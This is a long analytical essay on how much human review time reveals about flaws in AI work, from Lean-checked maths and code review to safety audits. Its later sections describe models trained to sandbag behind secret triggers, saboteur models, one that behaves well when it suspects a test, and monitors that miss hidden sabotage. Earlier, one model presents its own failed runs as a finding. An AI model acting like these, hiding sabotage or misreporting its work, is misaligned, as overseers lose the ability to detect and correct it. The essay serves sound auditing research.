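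Suppose a new model makes subtler mistakes, and the helper misses half of them instead of a fifth. If nothing else in the table changes, the average time with help falls slightly, to about 5.3 minutes, but the false acceptance rate rises to 45%. Judges without help would do just as badly. Tracking only the assisted time would not reveal the problem, because a judge who trusts a mistaken approval finishes as quickly as one who trusts a correct one.

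The unaided group has to judge the same outputs as the aided group, because AI helpers tend to fail on difficult ones. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, even unaided raters did worse on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong, so bad advice did not cause all of the aided raters' low accuracy on those sentences. Comparing the same raters before and after they get help provides weaker evidence than using an unaided group. In Dong and colleagues' study of teaching videos, raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. But they were scoring the videos for the second time, and no group rescored them without the AI, so the second look alone might have helped.

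Experimenters can also measure how much bad advice changes the verdict by planting errors in the helper's advice, such as replacing a correct warning with an approval for a random half of the judges. Recording whether judges open the source or run the program would then distinguish those who stopped checking from those who checked and were misled. The two groups need different remedies. Judges who stopped checking might do better if they had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, which Jain and colleagues note can reduce over-reliance. But this uses up some of the time the helper saved, and it does little for judges who looked carefully and still couldn't see the flaw.

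## What review of real AI work shows

In ordinary work, there is no answer key, nobody assigns checkers at random, and people decide how carefully to review the AI output they receive. Their experience is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment, but it covers work too large for any laboratory study, such as proofs that run to millions of lines. It also shows how long people take to repair a flawed output after they find the flaw.

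### Three withdrawals in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

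Someone found that flaw in less than a day, but this is little evidence about the other 719 manuscripts. They are censored observations, and nobody knows how long anyone has searched them for flaws. Papers on famous problems presumably had many readers at once, while some of the others may have had none. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*.

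At 20 hours per manuscript, which is probably too few for difficult research, a referee would need about 14,400 hours to check all 722 by hand, or eight years of full-time work. No single person could do it anyway, because each field has its own specialists. Mathematicians had a milder form of this problem before AI. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls it a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result.

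### From reading the proof to reading the statement

Software can do much of this checking. About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code.

The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example. A piece of code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and can't be proved. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

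A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof will pass. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and a one-line proof would be enough. A person therefore has to read the statement and every definition it uses.

This reading shows that the code for some of OpenAI's papers proves something other than the main theorem. By Xena's count, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to mean that it did would be wrong about roughly one in eight.

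The amount a person must read to check a formal theorem statement varies widely. A statement that uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, may take minutes to read, because human experts have already checked those definitions. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalised in October 2026, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions and has a proof of 43.1 million lines. At 100 lines an hour, a person could read the definitions in about 56 hours, but the proof would take about 240 working years.

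When the post appeared, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all those definitions. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem lists every possible finite simple group, so a definition that left one out would make the statement false and impossible to prove. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because a list with extra entries is easier to prove complete.

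Checking the proof itself depends more on computing power than on reading. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He could confirm that the code worked only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel can also have bugs. AI agents found faults in Lean's kernel, and its developers responded by adding other kernels, including con-leche, which comes with a proof of its own soundness (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Mathematicians used it to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner, who created con-leche, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked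 to.

Someone who has written a theorem knows what they meant it to state, so they can check the formal statement faster than anyone else. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can now use AI and Lean to verify their own papers. When a model writes the paper, no person starts with that knowledge, and the reader has to work out the intended theorem from the text. This is one reason good definitions matter. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it as fast as possible could cause lasting damage.

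Proof checkers such as Lean can check whether a result is correct, but not whether a paper meets academic standards, which is also part of a referee's work. After OpenAI released earlier results in August 2026, experts accused the company of research misconduct, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI said it took responsibility for the results' correctness and would update the paper.

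### Errors in a human proof

Axiom's project also shows what human review can miss. The original proof of the classification fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with about 1,200 more pages.

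In 24 days, Axiom's staff and dozens of AI agents translated the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Another 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, about one every 440 pages. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. The theorem is true, but the proof was wrong (Cook, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, 2026). In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe finding the fault in a published argument and proving the theorem by another route.

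The 34 problems Axiom found in 500 human articles can't be meaningfully compared with the three withdrawals from 722 AI manuscripts, because Axiom had to supply every step of the argument, so almost any gap would have stopped its work, whereas OpenAI's readers had one day and didn't have to read anything. Axiom's count does show that decades without a reported error don't prove that a long argument is sound, whoever wrote it. Formalisation also comes close to producing a complete list of an argument's flaws, which ordinary review doesn't.

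### Code that passes its tests

Programmers have had automatic checks for much longer, but software tests are far weaker than a proof checker because they try only some inputs. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has twice compared code that passes tests with code that an open-source project's maintainers would accept. Maintainers look after the project and decide which changes to merge into it.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its work was fit to merge as it stood. Common problems were missing tests, poor documentation and bad formatting. METR estimated that fixing the code that passed would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

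The sample was small and the model is old, but the repair time adds information that the success rates leave out. The success rate was 38% counting passed tests and zero counting mergeable work. A developer who started from the passing code could still have avoided much of the work, as long as finding the problems didn't take too long.

A larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems with automatic tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

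The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, to avoid blaming the models for some of the reviewers' inconsistency. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted score would be 50%. The models were still at a disadvantage because they couldn't respond to comments and try again, as a human contributor would.

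METR's rejected changes, like some programs in Wen and colleagues' timed experiment, passed simple tests but had faults that only a closer look revealed. The faulty programs in the experiment gave wrong answers, while many of METR's rejected changes worked but would have made the project harder to maintain.

People also misjudge how long such work takes. In another METR study from 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a randomly chosen half. They took 19% longer when they could use the tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer apply. But review times based on people's own estimates could be wrong by a similar amount.

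### Reports that are cheap to write

Maintainers can at least run tests on a proposed code change, but a report of a security flaw often comes with nothing to run, so somebody has to find out whether the flaw exists. The curl project, led by Daniel Stenberg, develops a data transfer program used by billions of devices. In 2019, it began paying rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities. By 2025, people were using chatbots to produce long, confident reports of flaws that didn't exist.

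In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's security reports were AI-generated junk. Three or four members of a seven-person security team reviewed each report, usually spending about half an hour apiece and sometimes up to three hours. Only about 5% of all reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

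The falling share of genuine reports can explain most of the burden. If three or four people spend half an hour each on a false report, it takes 1.5 to 2 hours of work. When 15% of reports are genuine, the team refutes between five and six false ones for each real vulnerability, which takes around 10 hours. At 5%, it refutes 19, which takes around 33 hours. The time spent per vulnerability has more than tripled, even though no single report has become harder to check. Only some of this increase comes from AI, since obvious AI junk made up a fifth of the reports and many others were also false.

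The team couldn't save time by quickly dismissing suspicious reports, because ignoring a real vulnerability could harm many people. A false report may also take longer to refute than a real one takes to confirm, as with the nonexistent bugs that AI critic models report.

Some AI-assisted reports are useful. In autumn 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of possible faults that AI tools had found, and it led to about 50 corrections. By spring 2026, Stenberg was receiving fewer junk reports but many more good ones, and spent hours every day on them. Total review time can stay high even as the quality of the AI's work improves, because someone still has to read each good report carefully and fix the fault.

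### Grading professional work

Office work often has nothing like a test to pass, so people have to grade the results by hand. Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Six models each got about as much background information as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task.

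In October 2026, the two best AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job. The criteria the models met may have been the easier ones, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. A person still has to find and fix each mistake.

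Some of those mistakes would be hard to notice. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader of the final report would have to examine the set-up or the raw outputs to learn that this was an error.

Epoch repeated the study with newer models in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees. When graded by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are nearly tied on Epoch's general index of capability. The models also rated their own work above better work by people, so they couldn't yet replace the human graders.

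The *Remote Labor Index* sets a similar standard for freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. These scores measure how often a client could accept the work, but not how long the client would take to recognize unacceptable work.

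OpenAI did include that time in *GDPval* (2025), an evaluation with tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience compared a model's work with another professional's, without knowing which was which. Doing a task took an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a result took 109 minutes. OpenAI calculated the expected time for someone who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task alone if the result is not good enough:

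*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *w* the chance that the work is good enough and *H* the time an expert needs to do the work alone. For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes and *w* about 39%. The table shows what follows from these figures. Of its last two rows, which are not OpenAI's, one assumes that an expert can repair failed work in a third of the usual time, as in METR's first study, and the other assumes a hurried review.

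| Way of working | Expected minutes | Speed compared with an expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 404 | 1.0 times |
| GPT-5, no review | 4.5 | 90 times |
| Review once, redo failures | 360 | 1.1 times |
| Review and retry until good enough | 291 | 1.4 times |
| Review once, repair failures in a third of the time | 196 | 2.1 times |
| Review for 20 minutes, redo failures | 271 | 1.5 times |

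Most of the apparent ninetyfold gain disappears when someone has to check the work. Given these times, trying the model first is faster only if it succeeds in more than 28% of attempts. Repairing failures instead of starting again makes a large difference, although METR's one-third figure applied only to code that had already passed tests.

The last row shows a weakness in the formula, which assumes that the reviewer's verdict is always right. Cutting the review from 109 minutes to 20 makes the model seem more useful, but the reviewer will probably approve more bad work, and *T* doesn't include the consequences of those approvals.

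### Five minutes for an exam question

Benchmarks also depend on review. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very hard questions from nearly a thousand experts. Specialists reviewed the questions but didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for science, examined the exam's chemistry and biology questions in 2025. It used an AI agent to search the literature and had outside experts evaluate a sample of the answers. It estimated that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, which last about a millisecond, and theory suggests it would be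 solid at room temperature. The answer looks clever at first, and seeing why it is doubtful takes some knowledge of chemistry. The exam's creators later reviewed such questions themselves, and experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

The five-minute cap and the way questions were selected both contributed to the errors. The creators kept only questions that leading models had failed, and a model's correct answer is marked as a failure when the official answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions had wrong official answers, and models could solve 80% of the sound ones. Of every 100 questions, 19 sound ones and about 5 faulty ones would survive, so the share of faulty questions would rise from 5% to 21%. Reviewers need more time when the questions are harder for models, but the reviewers of this exam had very little.

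*HLE-Verified* (2026), a later revision of the exam, could confirm only 641 of the 2,500 questions without changes. It corrected another 1,170 and left 689 as uncertain. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI reviewed eight other benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, found three flawed, and could not judge the other four because they provided too little information.

### Estimating what reviewers missed

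These records include only the flaws that someone found. Planted flaws can supply the missing total, but they aren't always practical in real work. Another method, which biologists use to count animals and software engineers have used to count bugs, needs only two reviewers who work independently. Suppose one finds 12 flaws in a report, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first one found, and so probably finds about half of all flaws. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain.

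The estimate is too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others. If the report contained ten more flaws that neither reviewer had the knowledge to recognise, the calculation would still give 20. A specialist and a generalist would be a better pair of reviewers than two people with the same training or two copies of one AI model, because similar reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, which lowers the estimate.

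Review time in these records also depends heavily on the stakes. Mathematicians rushed to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and curl's team examined even implausible reports, while reviewers of an exam question could stop after five minutes. These times reflect the consequences of a mistake more than the difficulty of finding one. The experiments on replayed videos had a similar problem, because people looked longest at the clips they were unsure about.

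Reviewers usually know or suspect where the work came from, which can change how strictly they judge it. A maintainer who has just refuted ten invented reports may need less evidence to reject the eleventh, so the rejection rate can rise even if the quality of the reports stays the same. OpenAI's graders didn't know which work was the model's, and METR's maintainers judged human and AI changes by the same procedure. Curl's records have neither safeguard, so they are better evidence of the team's workload than of the reports' quality.

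## Human search time as evidence of safety

Reviewers of curl's reports and OpenAI's manuscripts checked individual pieces of work. Safety researchers also search whole AI systems for flaws, to help decide whether a company should release or rely on them. Anthropic, for example, audits new Claude models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) note that the company has cited these audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage its work. A long search that finds nothing may mean that the system has few flaws, or that it has many that are well hidden.

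### Two models with the same detection time

Suppose two companies ask similar experts to look for serious flaws in their models. Model A has 2 flaws, each of which takes an average of 100 hours to find. Model B has 40, each of which takes an average of 2,000 hours. If each flaw is as likely to turn up in one hour as in any other, the experts will find the first flaw after an average of 50 hours in both models.

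| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws | 2 | 40 |
| Average time to the first discovery | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Flaws found in 200 hours | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Flaws left after 200 hours | 0.3 | 36 |
| Share of equally hidden planted flaws found in 200 hours | 86% | 10% |

An evaluator who stopped at the first discovery would give both models the same score. Searching for longer helps a little, since evaluators soon stop finding new flaws in Model A. Planted flaws distinguish the models much better, but only if they are as hard to find as the real ones, and evaluators can't confirm that for real flaws they haven't found.

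A long search is also more reassuring when the flaw does no harm until someone finds it. A way around a model's safeguards is harmless until it is discovered, so if experts stand in for attackers, a longer search means better protection. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart in the expert effort needed to get around their safeguards for some kinds of malicious request. Every system tested was still vulnerable, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But an error in a safety experiment misleads people from the start, so the longer it takes to find, the longer they may act on a wrong result.

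### Auditing games

To test how well audits work, researchers can put a known problem into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. Marks and colleagues proposed such auditing games in 2025 and gave human research teams a model that had been trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. A follow-up by Anthropic researchers, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, says the time human teams take is hard to generalise from because auditors differ in skill, nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer, and recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible.

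The Anthropic researchers therefore built AI agents that could play the game repeatedly. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%.

Repeated attempts can also be used to compare auditing tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but the tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations.

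*AuditBench* measures the agent's success, not the hours a tool would save a human auditor, and the two could differ considerably. Some tools revealed useful evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately but didn't help the agent, which sometimes neglected them or couldn't separate the evidence from noise. Human auditors may have similar trouble, so measuring the time saved would require timing them with and without each tool.

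### Two hours and 240 hours

Two games with human auditors show that we can learn little from the number of hours they spent unless we know what they were looking for. Treutlein and colleagues' game had five models. They had trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, but had not trained them to hide it. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 transcripts of test conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to classify the models, and got all five right. The auditor put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two harmless models.

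In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors did far worse despite having far more time. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were honest, but the team gave two of them strange habits, such as switching languages, to attract suspicion. After 160 person-hours, a second team had classified only one model correctly. This second team was "confident" that only one model, Cedar, should be deployed, but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers.

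The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single worked example from a test restored its performance, and the auditors raised their estimate of the chance that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also cleared one of the honest models, but lowered their estimate for the other sandbagger from 93% to 49%, so they finished with two of five verdicts right. They ran out of time to try the method on every model and test. Later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have corrected two more verdicts.

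Extra hours would therefore have helped once the auditors had found a good method, but the first 160 hours left them confident in the wrong model. Someone who knew only that experts had examined Cedar for weeks and approved it would have been badly misled.

### Auditing research for sabotage

The largest exercise of this kind with human auditors had them examine research rather than models. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had one researcher run ten AI safety experiments honestly and then produce 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors did 104 audits, each limited to 90 minutes of active work. They had the full record of each project, two AI-written audits, AI assistants and unlimited computation for their own experiments.

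Every 30 minutes, auditors stated how likely they thought sabotage was. Shenoy and colleagues scored these answers by AUROC, the probability that auditors were more suspicious in a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged project than in one of an honest project. Guessing would give 0.5. The auditors scored 0.51 after 30 minutes, 0.56 after an hour and 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.77) after 90 minutes. If suspicion is normally distributed, a score of 0.59 means that average suspicion was only about 0.3 standard deviations higher for sabotaged projects (a d′ of 0.3), so the auditors could barely tell the two kinds of project apart.

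The auditors also had to identify the flaws, of which the sabotaged versions contained 33. They fully identified a flaw in 17% of the cases where they had the chance. Sixteen of the flaws were not found by anyone, even partially.

Checkpoints like these are a good way to study search time because they show what each additional half hour achieves. Here the improvement was small and could be due to chance. The results don't show whether ten hours would have been enough, and Shenoy and colleagues think auditors with more experience in AI safety research might do significantly better.

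### What a fruitless search rules out

Suppose a team searches a model for 300 hours and finds nothing. If it would discover flaws at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

λ = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

If a 300-hour search finds no flaws, the upper bound on the rate is one flaw per 100 hours. At any higher rate, a search of that length would find a flaw more than 95% of the time. Lowering the bound to one flaw per 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours of searching without finding a flaw, or about 17 years of full-time work by one person.

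This bounds how quickly the team finds flaws but doesn't bound how many exist. A rate of one discovery per 100 hours could come from a single flaw that takes 100 hours to find or from a thousand flaws that take 100,000 hours each.

A similar rule applies when people check outputs one by one. If reviewers find no flaws in 300 randomly chosen outputs, the upper bound on the share of flawed outputs is about 1%, provided they never miss one. If they catch only 17% of flaws, as the auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' exercise did, the bound rises to about 6%.

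### Why the discovery rate changes

Searchers differ in what they can find, but the calculation assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a discovery, whoever is searching. Suppose one expert in ten would find a certain flaw after 20 hours on average, and the other nine would never find it. The average rate is one discovery per 200 hours, so the formula gives a 22% chance that 300 hours of searching find nothing. If ten randomly chosen experts each search for 30 hours, the real chance is 45%. If one randomly chosen expert does all 300 hours, it is 90%. Finding nothing in 300 hours is therefore much stronger evidence of safety when many people share the search.

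Shenoy and colleagues' results support spreading search hours across several audits. A single audit identified 22% of the flaws, two audits together identified 34%, and all the audits of a project, which numbered three to six, identified 47%. These figures count a partial diagnosis as half a flaw. If each audit had an independent 22% chance of finding any given flaw, two would have found about 39%. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that auditors tended to find the same flaws.

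One project shows how misleading this agreement can be. It had six flaws, three of them major. All five auditors at least partly identified the same major flaw, but none identified either of the other two major flaws. Two auditors who had found only the shared flaw could apply the two-reviewer method and, because their findings overlapped completely, estimate that no flaws remained.

Searchers also run out of ideas. The agents that looked for the hidden goal tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, and spending more hours on a wrong hypothesis doesn't help find the goal. In that case, bringing in a new searcher may be more useful than giving the same one more time.

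New techniques can make earlier failures irrelevant, as the training method did for Cedar. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an even sharper change. The institute built a simulated computer network without deliberately including a way for an attacker to take it over. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, but the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. An upper bound calculated from the older model's failures would have been correct for that model but not for the newer ones.

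Finally, a model may behave differently during a test. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' transcripts, a saboteur reasoned that an unauthorised request might be a test and that good behaviour might earn it more freedom for sabotage later, then refused the request. If a model misbehaves only when it doesn't expect a test, the discovery rate during tests is zero, however long they last. Treutlein and colleagues warn that such models might pass their audit.

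A deliberate saboteur can also choose where to attack. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, a researcher rated how easy the sabotage in each project would be to catch. No human or AI auditor found any flaw in the two attacks rated hardest to catch.

### Twenty reviewers and 720 outputs

Even a reliable check is of limited use if there aren't enough people to carry it out. Twenty reviewers who each work six hours a day can check 720 outputs a day at ten minutes each, but only 60 at two hours each. If their organisation produces 720 outputs a day and a full review takes two hours, they can fully review only one output in twelve. Fully reviewing all of them would take 240 people.

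The reviewers could instead spend ten minutes on every output. If a full review catches 60% of flaws, fully reviewing a random twelfth of the outputs catches 5% of all flaws, so quick checks of every output are better if they catch more than 5%. This advantage may not last if developers train the model on the reviewers' verdicts, because this training can favour flaws that quick checks miss.

Random sampling works well for common problems. If 2% of outputs are flawed and a full review catches 60% of flaws, 60 reviews a day have a 97% chance of revealing at least one flaw within five days. The organisation can then look for the cause. But if a month's work contains a single disastrous output, the chance of catching it is only 5%.

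### Triage and its false alarms

When flaws are rare, reviewers need help deciding where to look. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, the auditor had two hours and 2,100 transcripts, which left less than four seconds for each, so the auditor read the ones the automated agent had scored as most concerning. The agent's overall summary and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two was too sparse among thousands of transcripts to stand out. The scores of individual transcripts were good enough for a person to find that evidence.

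The benefit of triage depends on how well the monitor separates flawed outputs from sound ones. The table is based on the assumptions that about seven of the 720 daily outputs (1%) are flawed and that reviewers can fully check 60.

| How the organisation chooses outputs to review | Outputs flagged | Flawed outputs that get a full review |
|---|---|---|
| At random | none | 0.6 |
| Monitor flags 51% of flawed and 31% of sound outputs | 225 | 1.0 |
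| Monitor flags 90% of flawed and 5% of sound outputs | 42 | 6.5 |

The middle row uses the rates that Shenoy and colleagues' auditors achieved at one level of suspicion. A monitor with those rates would flag almost four times as many outputs as the reviewers could handle, and fewer than 2% of the flagged outputs would be flawed. Shenoy and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, because half of their projects contained sabotage and real research would presumably contain far less.

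With the better monitor, reviewers have time to check 18 more outputs a day. They could choose these at random from the outputs the monitor approved, because otherwise nobody would learn what it misses.

An organisation could also limit itself to 60 outputs a day, which the same 20 people could review fully. That may be reasonable when each output is a major decision, but for routine programs it would lose most of the benefit of using AI.

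### Can human checking keep up?

Many safety researchers expect people to do a shrinking share of the checking. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* warns that unassisted people may be unable to keep up as developers produce more models and each audit has more to cover. In a 2026 article on automating alignment research, Anthropic similarly describes human researchers' time as the bottleneck. It also cites an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that human judgement is a problem too, because on tasks that are hard to supervise, people may approve an automated researcher's mistakes that they can't recognise. Anthropic therefore considers automation safer where an objective benchmark can show whether the work succeeded.

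Shenoy and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the human auditors, and an average identification score of 37%, compared with their 22%, even though it couldn't run experiments and didn't receive the two AI-written audits. Its advantage in identifying flaws is probably real, but the difference in AUROC is less certain because the exercise had only 22 projects.

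Others see ways to extend human checking. Treutlein and colleagues found that their audit still needed a person, who noticed what the automated summary had left out. Their saboteurs made no attempt to hide, however, so this success is weak evidence about subtler cases. Shenoy and colleagues expect people to audit very few cases in practice, but suggest tools that would direct people's attention to what most deserves it. People also fully identified one flaw that every AI auditor missed, though the AI auditors found some that every person missed.

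Combining people and AI doesn't yet solve the problem, since all the human and AI audits together failed to fully identify 13 of the 33 flaws, including five of the 17 major ones. Shenoy and colleagues also argue that developers who rely on AI auditors must either establish that the auditors are trustworthy or design the system to remain safe if one isn't. Regularly planting flaws in the work that a monitor checks would be one way to use scarce human time, since each test provides information about thousands of later verdicts.

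### What to report

A published search time should come with enough detail for others to interpret it, including how many judges there were, how experienced they were, how the evaluator selected them, and whether the result is for individuals or for the group. In Shenoy and colleagues' exercise, that last choice changes the identification score from 22% to 47%.

Judges respond to how they are scored. To win Taylor and colleagues' game, the auditors had to assign every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model at most 50%. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their estimates. A report should also state what judges gain by finding a flaw and lose by raising a false alarm.

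A search-time figure needs to come with the names and dates of the tools used, since an AI assistant released six months later could change the result. Shenoy and colleagues allowed any AI agent released by 1 June 2026. The figure also needs a stated time limit and a definition of what counts towards it. Shenoy and colleagues stopped the clock while experiments ran if the auditor wasn't otherwise working, and they didn't count time spent writing reports. Taylor and colleagues' auditors developed many of their methods before the clock started, so the 160 hours understate the work involved.

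An evaluator should report how many flaws were known to exist, who planted them, how serious they were and how many the judges missed. The results should include judges who found nothing as censored observations, noting when and why each one stopped. The uncertainty should cover the choice of both flaws and judges. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors can't support statistical guarantees, and one person did all the sabotage in Shenoy and colleagues' exercise.

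For example, an evaluator might report that eight security engineers searched a system for 40 hours each, using a named AI assistant and earning a bonus for every confirmed flaw. Together they found seven of ten planted flaws and one unplanted flaw, and raised four false alarms. Three of them found nothing. If the planted flaws were typical, the 70% detection rate gives an estimate of about 1.4 unplanted flaws in the system, including the one found. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 35% to 93%, and at the lower end, the estimate would be about three flaws.
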